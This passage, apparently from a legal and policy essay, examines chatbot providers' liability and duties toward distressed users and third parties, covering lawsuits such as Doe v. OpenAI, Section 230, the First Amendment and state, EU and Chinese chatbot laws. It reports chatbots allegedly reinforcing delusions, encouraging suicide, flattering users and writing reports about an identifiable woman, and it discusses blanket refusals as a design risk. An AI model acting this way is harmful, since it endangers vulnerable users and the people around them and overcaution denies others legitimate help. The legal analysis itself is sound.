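His messages became threatening over the following weeks, and Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had failed to move him there in time.

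Doe's entrustment claim is that OpenAI restored and continued the user's access when it knew, or should have known, that he was likely to use ChatGPT dangerously. Her evidence of knowledge is unusually strong for a case like this because it involves people as well as software. OpenAI employees had apparently reviewed the account, and the alleged victim had told the company who he was and what he was doing.

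The weapons flag may be weaker evidence than it first seems. A reviewer could have correctly decided that the man was not building a weapon and still missed that he was seriously ill and fixated on a woman. The complaint also suggests that the reviewer had access to conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows those titles from a screenshot the man sent her in late September, about four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed when the review took place.

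The second title may not have been about violence. In *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that it referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. He admits that he is guessing, but the file names in the man's emails are consistent with his reading. Doe's message in November is much better evidence of knowledge, because nobody had to interpret it.

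Doe asked the court for an emergency order to cut off the man's access, prevent him from opening new accounts, and make OpenAI tell her if he tried to return. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the November emails unless the company was referring to his release or the threatened lawsuit.

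On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also gave the company four days to hand the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The order mainly stopped OpenAI from reversing its own suspension a second time. An order like this protects a claimant while a case is pending, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI owed Doe a duty.

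Doe also wants a permanent injunction. Her demands, listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, include independent audits, a ban on diagnostic-style reports about identifiable people, and a requirement that OpenAI record its reasons whenever it reverses a safety flag. The last requirement would be a small burden, and it would have forced OpenAI to explain what changed between 28 and 29 August.

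Volokh doubts most of her claims because her injuries seem to be emotional rather than physical. Product liability usually requires injury to a person or property, and negligence law compensates purely emotional harm in only a few kinds of cases. He thinks a defamation claim might have worked better, since ChatGPT allegedly made false and damaging statements about her, but the complaint doesn't include one.

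### What Google knew about Jonathan Gavalas

In *Gavalas v. Google*, described earlier, the father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it. Lior adds that the flags were for sensitive content, and that the son had reportedly uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying and declaring his love for the chatbot. Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told the son it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline.

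The case tests whether a company has actual knowledge of something that only its software has detected. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* gives some guidance, because one of the claims against Google required actual knowledge. She compared cases against banks whose customers had committed fraud. In one, the claimant alleged that the bank had ignored red flags such as unusual transactions, which the court held wasn't enough to show actual knowledge. In another, the bank's own investigator had examined the accounts and quickly concluded that something was wrong, which the court held could show actual knowledge.

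By that standard, 38 flags that nobody read seem to be ignored red flags, and their number doesn't change that. If an employee opened even one of them and saw the video, Google would be much closer to the second bank. OpenAI already seems closer to the second bank in Doe's case, because it told her former boyfriend that it had reviewed his account.

An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require actual knowledge, so the father could still argue that Google should have looked. A reasonable company might not read every flag, but it would be hard to defend a system that counts an account's flags and never sends the account to a person, however many there are. The flags could also help him show that harm was foreseeable, unless a single story had triggered them all.

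### Lior's duty to protect

Lior argues that courts should extend the *Tarasoff* principle to AI companies that learn a user is dangerous. She would start with a narrow duty that applies when automated systems have flagged an interaction. The company might then have to restrict the account, or alert the police or an emergency contact. She would consider extending the duty to self-harm, and suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

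One advantage of this duty is that a court could judge whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why the model wrote what it did. Lior also thinks the duty might be simpler for AI companies than for therapists, who must break professional confidentiality to give a warning. The law gives less protection to what users tell a chatbot than to what patients tell a therapist. This makes the duty easier to impose, but users might still stop confiding.

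Lior acknowledges several obstacles. Even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and content moderators usually have less training. *Tarasoff* involved a victim whom the doctors could identify, whereas a user who expresses rage at the world in general hasn't identified anybody for the company to warn. A broad duty could also encourage mass surveillance, or push companies to stop monitoring so that they don't learn of threats. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, much as the Supreme Court of Canada did with bars.

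A duty to protect also may not require refusing service, because a warning may be enough to satisfy it. Doe already knew that her former boyfriend was dangerous, so a warning would have told her little. She wanted OpenAI to stop helping him, and entrustment claims concern that kind of help. At Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, OpenAI had closed the account but told nobody.

### The coordinated cases and *Lyons*

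On 3 February 2026, a judge approved the coordination of ChatGPT suits from several California counties, including one by Adam Raine's parents, in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. According to the National Law Review, claimants in the twelve cases commonly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. Lawyers later told the court to expect at least 50 suits, according to MLex.

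Coordination puts the cases before one judge for shared questions but doesn't merge them. A ruling on duty in the coordinated cases would matter far more than the one in *Garcia* because it would apply California law to dozens of claims at once. The February order dealt only with procedure.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, his estate is suing in federal court over his death. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

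The judge didn't rule on duty, but his reasoning bears on it. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged delusions and harm to others isn't necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm. One set of conversations can therefore lead to a first-party claim and a third-party claim with different outcomes. A jury might find that OpenAI should have foreseen a suicide but not a killing, or that its safeguards were adequate for one and not the other.

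OpenAI has argued against a duty to third parties in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The argument about what it could have known depends on the facts of that case and would be much harder to make in *Doe*. If a court accepted in general terms that there was no duty to warn, its ruling would also defeat Lior's proposal.

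The state attorneys general mostly avoid these questions by suing over deceptive safety claims. Florida's attorney general instead announced after the university shooting that he would subpoena OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If the states win, OpenAI may have to change what it tells the public or pay penalties, but no user will gain a right to protection. The suits could still help individual claimants by uncovering internal documents about what the company knew.

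### Misuse, suicide and causation

In a San Francisco suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI's first defence was that the boy had misused ChatGPT (Kang 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse is often a good defence when a product's maker could not have expected it. But a company can usually foresee that some distressed teenagers will ask a chatbot about suicide, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to them. Breaking the terms of use might reduce a user's damages without defeating the claim, just as the Canadian courts held Menow one-third responsible for his own injuries.

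A related defence is that the suicide was an intervening cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks this link. The families can reply that the precaution was meant to prevent suicide, so the suicide can't excuse the company. Similarly, a hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone can't escape liability by pointing to the act its staff were supposed to prevent.

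The reply is strong once a duty exists, but it can't create one. In *Garcia*, Conway noted that under Florida law, a defendant with no legal duty isn't liable for another person's suicide. The claim that the user chose freely is weaker for someone who is manic or psychotic than for an adult who has thought about death for years, and weaker still if the chatbot encouraged the suicide.

Even if a court recognises a duty, a family must show that the chatbot made a difference to the outcome. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide negligence claims. Many of these users were already unwell, and the medical evidence mostly shows chatbots worsening an illness rather than starting one. A transcript can show that a model endorsed a plan, but not what the user would have done if it had refused. A family claiming that the company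 should have refused service would also have to answer the argument that the user would have opened a rival's app.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a libel, for example, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook.

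The legal protection for companies that carry other people's content doesn't cover content that the company helped to create, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. A chatbot provider could still argue that its model only reworks other people's writing in response to what the user types. In *Bouck*, a case against a social media platform, a court accepted at an early stage that generative AI tools could make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision binds no other court and that an appeals court may never endorse it.

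Section 230 may be a bigger obstacle to claims about a user's access than to claims about a model's replies. A social media company's decision to let someone keep an account looks like a publisher's decision about whose words to publish, and Doe's complaint is partly that OpenAI let a dangerous man keep his account. But ChatGPT doesn't publish its users' messages to anyone, and Doe objects mostly to reports that ChatGPT itself wrote. The more a claim relies on what the user wrote or did elsewhere, the easier it is for the company to invoke Section 230.

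### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Volokh argues that it blocks most negligence claims based on what a chatbot says. Courts have rejected claims that a video game led a 14-year-old to commit murder, that a film about gangs led to a fatal stabbing, and that a song led a 19-year-old to take his own life. The speech in these cases didn't fall within any of the narrow exceptions to First Amendment protection, such as incitement.

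The courts gave two main reasons. First, if publishers had to pay whenever a vulnerable person reacted badly, they would remove anything that might lead to a lawsuit, and everyone else would lose access to it. Second, negligence is a vague standard, because a jury decides afterwards whether the publisher took enough care. Volokh thinks the same principles should apply to AI output, chiefly because users have an interest in tools whose output isn't restricted by legal pressure. He accepts that the law here is at an early stage and hard to predict.

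His argument is a serious objection to liability for dark or disturbing content as such, which would give companies another reason for blanket refusals.

However, a chatbot writes each reply for one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die, whereas a song is the same for every listener. The record company in Volokh's example could not have known that one listener was in danger, and could have protected him only by withdrawing the song from everyone. A duty to respond to what one user has disclosed would leave the chatbot's company free to discuss suicide with other users. This greatly reduces the harm to other readers that the courts were trying to prevent, although the First Amendment still covers the replies, as it covers a private letter.

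Claimants can also base their case on what the company did, rather than what its model wrote, such as restoring an account, ignoring a victim's email or failing to send repeated flags to a reviewer. Doe's entrustment claim suits this approach fairly well. But OpenAI restored access to a tool for producing text, so the claim still raises a free speech problem, now concerning the user's speech.

At the emergency hearing in April, OpenAI argued that a total ban could violate the man's own rights. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The order would stop the man from using ChatGPT for anything, including ordinary information he might want. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* reports the argument from an assistant's notes and adds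 that the judge apparently didn't discuss it.

Volokh shares the concern and asks whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail account in the same way. He has no constitutional objection to OpenAI closing the account voluntarily, since the First Amendment restricts only the government. But a court order is government action, and the man wasn't a party to the case, so nobody heard his side. A state can restrict the speech of someone it has jailed or committed to a hospital, but Volokh doubts that a judge can do so by an emergency order in someone else's lawsuit.

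Doe's lawyers could reply that *Packingham* concerned a permanent rule for a whole class of people, while this order covered one man for about three weeks, after an arrest and a finding that he was unfit for trial. That seems a good answer for an emergency order, but it would be less convincing for an indefinite ban. The court could deal with much of the problem by notifying the man and giving him a lawyer before extending the order.

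A narrower order would have barred ChatGPT from writing about Doe and let the user keep using it for everything else. This would have protected much more of his speech, but a judge would then be telling a company which subjects its model may discuss with him, and American courts are especially suspicious of content-based restrictions. A suspension avoids that problem by cutting off everything. Courts may therefore find it harder than providers do to choose modulated service over refusal.

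## Statutes and regulations that require detection and response

State legislatures imposed duties on chatbot providers while courts were still deciding whether providers owe vulnerable users anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service. None of the laws described below requires a provider to stop serving an adult because that adult is in distress, whereas a bartender's central duty is to stop serving a customer who is visibly drunk.

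### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user’s social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Coverage depends on what the software can do, so a general assistant with a memory and a friendly manner seems to be covered even if its maker sells it as a work tool. The statute exempts productivity bots only if people use them for nothing else.

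A provider may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the provider maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. This works more like a condition of operating than a duty to refuse service, because a provider with a protocol can go on serving everyone. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis line whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the provider must publish the protocol's details online. The protection covers adults as well as minors.

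The statute has no separate test of actual or constructive knowledge. A claimant could therefore argue that a provider breaks the law whenever a user expresses the thought and no referral appears. A provider could answer that its duty is to maintain a protocol, and that any protocol will miss some cases. The second reading seems more workable, since even a good detector would miss many thousands of people a week, but the text doesn't settle the point. Neither reading requires a referral for a manic user who feels invincible or for a dependent user.

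Providers must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The statute doesn't define these methods, set a minimum accuracy or assign anyone to approve them. The phrase appears among the provisions on annual reports, so a provider could argue that it governs how it counts cases for the state, not how it detects them in a live conversation.

Starting on 1 July 2027, each provider must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The office will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret because it will include false positives and leave out missed cases.

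Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The right belongs to "a person", not only to a user, so a relative or someone the user attacked might try to sue. The $1,000 minimum makes little difference after a death, when actual damages would be far larger, but it matters more when many people suffer smaller harms that are hard to value in dollars. For example, 10,000 claimants with one violation each could recover $10 million.

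SB 243 leaves a provider's other legal duties in place, so a company that complied with it fully could still face the negligence claims described in the previous section.

### SB 1119 and the duty that California dropped

California went further for children in 2026, after two failed attempts. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They halted it after child safety groups and others criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 1119 built on the abandoned measure, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

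GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which has the short title "Adam's Law". Most of the law's duties to child users start on 1 July 2027. It keeps the SB 243 protocol for users of all ages and adds a second step for those under 18. If the provider determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both.

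A provider could therefore comply by showing a call button, and the parents might not find out in time. The provider also decides for itself whether the step is required, so a company that sets a high bar for "credible and imminent", or rarely has anyone check, will seldom have to act. British gambling companies have similar discretion, but their regulator requires them to check their numbers against an outside estimate.

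SB 1119 has stronger protections against dependence. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to another or send push notifications, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limits are the closest California comes to requiring refusal of service, but they apply to every child, whether or not the child shows signs of vulnerability.

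Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious or using excessive flattery. They can do this without identifying which children are vulnerable. Moore and colleagues found some of these behaviours in the logs of people whom chatbots had harmed, and an auditor could test for them with simulated users.

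Adults get these protections only if the provider chooses not to check ages and so must treat every user as a child. Few providers of general assistants are likely to choose this, because it would limit adults who use the assistant for work, such as lawyers and programmers, to two hours a day.

Before the bill passed, legislators removed its broadest duty, which would have required providers to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of specified harms to a minor. They also removed a provision that would have let families seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant in addition to compensating the victim (versions collected by CalMatters, 2026). The version that the Assembly committee considered in July would also have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. That would have covered many more cases than an imminent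 threat of suicide and sent parents many more false alarms.

The committee recorded opposition from a start-up group worried about cost and from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the obligations too prescriptive and burdensome. The final law requires an independent audit every two years, starting by 2029, but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. The exemption protects small firms from a large expense, but it also means that a small company whose whole business is romantic chatbots might go unaudited for five years.

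Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, but without SB 243's $1,000 minimum, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement rules don't start until July 2027. California may therefore require fewer protections for children in the first half of 2027 than it did in 2026.

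### New York's two laws

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). This wording is closer to constructive knowledge than California's, because a provider that made only a token effort to detect suicidal statements would break the law even if it knew of none.

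However, it covers fewer products. The definitions in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) cover systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three. The law exempts software designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt. This helps explain why a trade association asked California to adopt New York's definition.

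Only the attorney general can enforce Article 47, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of violation would cost at most about $5.5 million, which could ruin a start-up but would hardly matter to Google.

Governor Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which clearly includes general assistants. It bans twelve kinds of feature for minors, including flattery or sycophancy, claims to have human emotions, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Providers must check users' ages before offering these features to anyone. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

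Two of the bans could interfere with detecting distress. One forbids using information about a minor's mental health that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. OpenAI's safety summaries use such information when they carry a warning sign from one day's chat into the next. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

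The other bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Asking "Are you safe?" after a teenager mentions wanting to die is surely a direct response. It is less clear whether a chatbot could ask the same question of a teenager who asks who would look after the dog. A cautious company might tell its model to avoid such questions altogether, although asking is one of the easiest ways to find out whether a possible warning sign is real.

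Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can make rules under the law and could use them to exempt safety checks.

### The other states

Hawaii's law is already in force, and the other nine laws in the comparison by Tobey and colleagues take effect in 2027. The laws differ most in the products they cover. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska broadly cover bots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*.

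Oregon has the most demanding crisis protocol. The Oregon Legislature requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal intent, while California's statute does not apply the phrase "evidence-based" to detection itself. The chatbot must interrupt the conversation to link the user to the national crisis line, or optionally to a youth line if the user is known to be under 25. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the provider must intervene again based on clinical best practice. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Cracks Down on AI Chatbots With New Mental Health Safety Rules* reports possible damages of $1,000 per violation.

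The second intervention makes sense because many people who see a helpline number don't call it. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about what that intervention should be, but the wording would at least make it hard for a provider to claim that showing the same banner repeatedly counts as a protocol. Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

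Washington's detection rules cover eating disorders, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* also restricts manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship when the user is known to be a minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's law as the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws and California's SB 243 as the most limited. All three let individuals sue.

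Connecticut comes closest to requiring refusal. Its law, which resembles the California bill that Newsom vetoed, forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Providers cannot prove that a language model is incapable of such interactions, so a cautious provider might exclude everyone under 18. Because that exclusion would depend on age, a suicidal adult would still have access.

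Several of the twelve laws extend their protocols to severe emotional crises or violence towards others. But none of the four California and New York statutes lists delusion among the conditions a provider must detect. Their bans on flattery and claims of consciousness should make delusions less likely to grow. However, these bans protect mainly children, and many of the people in the case reports and lawsuits were adults.

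### Congress and the attempt to override state law

The Associated Press reported in late October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known chatbot proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The ban would create a full duty to refuse service, but one again triggered by age.

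Congress could also pre-empt state laws by overriding them with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws, as noted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so Trump used the order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and to request a federal bill pre-empting them.

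The order said that such a bill should not override state child safety laws. If Congress followed that advice, SB 1119 and New York's second law would probably survive, while the crisis protocols for adults in SB 243 and Article 47 would be at greater risk of preemption. The order has not deterred state legislatures so far, since most of the laws described here came after it.

### Europe, Britain and China

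Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system aims to materially distort that person's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

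The ban covers adults and general assistants, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm. But it may not cover people in a temporary crisis, because EU law usually treats disability as a long-term impairment. It might protect a man with a long history of psychosis but not one having his first manic episode after a week without sleep. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, not just that it failed to notice it.

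Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, criticizes EU law more broadly in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026). Wu argues that EU law protects individual rights and regulates product safety, and that neither approach suits harm that grows out of a relationship. The law tends to treat vulnerability as fixed, but a healthy person may become vulnerable through using an AI companion. Product rules also focus on the product, when the user needs continuing care.

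Wu proposes a "relational duty of care" that starts when a user is in serious need and falls mainly on the company operating the application. Courts and regulators would use it to interpret existing rights and safety standards, so it wouldn't require a new statute. Wu's diagnosis is persuasive, especially for dependence, but the proposal leaves open the hardest practical question, which is how to detect serious need. A company has to detect it before it can respond, and its detector will be wrong about many people.

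Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that talks to only one user and doesn't search the web mostly falls outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Illegal content includes encouragement of suicide, so the extension would restrict what a chatbot may write, but it wouldn't require the provider to notice that a user is unwell.

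China's internet regulator proposed rules much closer to a duty towards visibly vulnerable users. Its draft measures on human-like interactive AI, published for comment in December 2025, would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or self-harm, a person would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

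The Chinese draft named dependence as a trigger for adults, which SB 243 and Article 47 do not. Having a human take over the conversation would avoid the main objection to refusal, because the user would still have someone to talk to. But it would be extremely expensive for a service the size of ChatGPT, and a rule that makes companies continuously assess every user's emotions is much more intrusive in a country where the state can readily demand the results. Chinese regulators often revise such drafts before they take effect.

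### Enforcement so far

Most of the state laws haven't taken effect, so there has been little to enforce. When Article 47 took effect, Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of it, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The largest public actions, including the eight states' suits against OpenAI, have relied on older consumer protection laws. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* mentions a suit by Kentucky's attorney general, reportedly the first by a state against a companion chatbot company.

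States can already enforce consumer protection law, and it covers AI assistants of every kind. But it mostly penalizes misleading claims and unfair practices, so a company that promised its users nothing would be harder to hold liable.

### A protocol or reasonable care

A protocol rule is much easier to follow and enforce than a duty of reasonable care. A company can check in an afternoon whether it has published a protocol and whether its chatbot shows a crisis line. A regulator can check from outside with a few test accounts, as Common Sense Media did, without waiting for someone to die. The company also faces less risk that a jury will judge it in hindsight.

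A company can comply with these laws and still fail the user. Google says Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline. If so, the company may have met the referral requirement of a law like SB 243, regardless of how it responded to the flags his father alleges. The man in the *Doe* case would not have triggered that requirement, because the reported warning signs were delusion and a fixation on someone else.

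A reasonableness standard could cover both men. It could also change with the research, so a response that was reasonable in 2026 might be careless by 2029 if trials had shown that a different one worked. But it gives companies little guidance in the meantime, since even clinicians sometimes disagree about what a good reply is. A company worried about liability might make its assistant refuse to discuss anything sad.

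In practice the laws combine protocols with flexible standards. New York requires reasonable efforts within its protocol, Oregon refers to clinical best practice, and SB 1119 requires measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks a company has identified. These standards let the legal requirements improve as the evidence does, but they also bring back some of the uncertainty that a protocol was supposed to remove.

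Providers would like more certainty in return for compliance. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* for clear requirements on concrete features and a narrow defence for companies that could show good-faith compliance. The Texas safe harbour for bars is a similar bargain. A chatbot version could deny protection to companies whose own records show that they ignored repeated flags.

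The best choice probably depends on the user's state. A fixed rule suits cases where a user states a plan to die, because the trigger is fairly clear and a referral imposes almost no burden. It doesn't yet suit delusion or dependence, because detectors are unreliable and nobody has tested the responses properly. For these, rules on the chatbot's own behaviour, such as the bans on flattery and claims of consciousness, seem more promising than a duty to identify affected users. Legislators have so far written those rules mainly for children.

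The table compares the main laws by the five parts of a duty.

| Law | Trigger | Knowledge | Required act | People protected | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 243** (in force) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Not specified | Maintain and publish a protocol; refer to a crisis line | All users, apparently including those of general assistants | Private suits; at least $1,000 per violation |
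| **California SB 1119** (mostly from July 2027) | Being under 18; imminent threat of suicide or self-harm for the extra step | Provider's own determination of the threat | Time limits; curbs on fostering dependence; parental notice or a direct crisis connection | Children, apparently including those using general assistants | Up to $15,000 per child; private suits for actual harm |
| **New York Article 47** (in force) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect | Maintain a protocol; refer to a crisis service | All users of AI companions; general assistants may be exempt | Up to $15,000 a day |
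| **New York's second law** (from January 2027) | Being under 18 | Age check | Remove twelve features, including sycophancy | Minors, including those using general assistants | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| **Oregon SB 1546** (from January 2027) | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Evidence-based detection | Interrupt and refer; intervene again if it continues | All users of AI companions | Private suits; $1,000 per violation |
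| **Washington HB 2225** (from January 2027) | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Reasonable methods of detection | Refer to help; limit manipulation of minors | All users, with extra rules for minors | Private suits; consumer protection law |
| **EU AI Act ban** (in force) | Exploiting age, disability or social situation | Intent not needed | Don't supply or use such a system | Everyone, but a passing crisis may not count | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
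| **China's December 2025 draft** | Extreme emotion, dependence, or a stated plan for suicide or self-harm | Provider must assess users | Intervene; a person takes over in the gravest cases | All users of human-like services | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

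## Paternalism, equal access and privacy

Most of the stricter chatbot laws protect children, and few people object to overruling a child for the child's own good. A duty to restrict distressed adults' use of an assistant is harder to defend. An adult may want a conversation that others think is bad for them, may need the same assistant for work, and may have told it things they would tell nobody else.

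### The right to a risky conversation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor thinks it will benefit that person. Closing an unwilling user's account to protect them clearly fits this definition. Declining to agree with a user who claims to have discovered faster-than-light travel probably doesn't, because nobody has a right to a chatbot's agreement. Some of the mildest forms of modulated service therefore need no special defence.

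John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). If an official sees a man stepping onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if crossing is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill made an exception for children and anyone delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. That exception would cover many people in a manic episode.

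The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the idea of soft paternalism. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he warned that adults whom the state treats as children will become like children, because they lose the habit of judging for themselves. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may stop people harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it has to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. This soft paternalism differs from hard paternalism, which would sometimes overrule an informed and voluntary choice.

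Feinberg was writing mainly about criminal law, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes to discourage smoking. A duty on chatbot providers doesn't threaten users with prison, but it still denies them something they wanted. The objection to paternalism therefore remains even when the law acts through a company.

Few choices are perfectly voluntary. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson writes that Feinberg thought duress, a factual mistake, bad reasoning, haste or an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking could make a choice less than fully voluntary. Feinberg therefore asked whether a choice was voluntary enough, and set a higher standard when the harm was greater and harder to undo. A user's choice to chat until 3 a.m. and be tired at work easily meets that standard, but a plan to die has to meet a much higher one.

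### Whether mania, psychosis and suicidal crisis qualify

Psychosis often involves a mistake of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. Even people wary of paternalism would hold him back, and the same reasoning covers a user who stops taking medicine because he believes he is immortal. But his delusion doesn't make his request for help with a tax return any less voluntary. The Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales, similarly treats capacity as specific to a particular decision at a particular time, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove that a person lacks it. This reasoning favours blocking a topic over closing an account.

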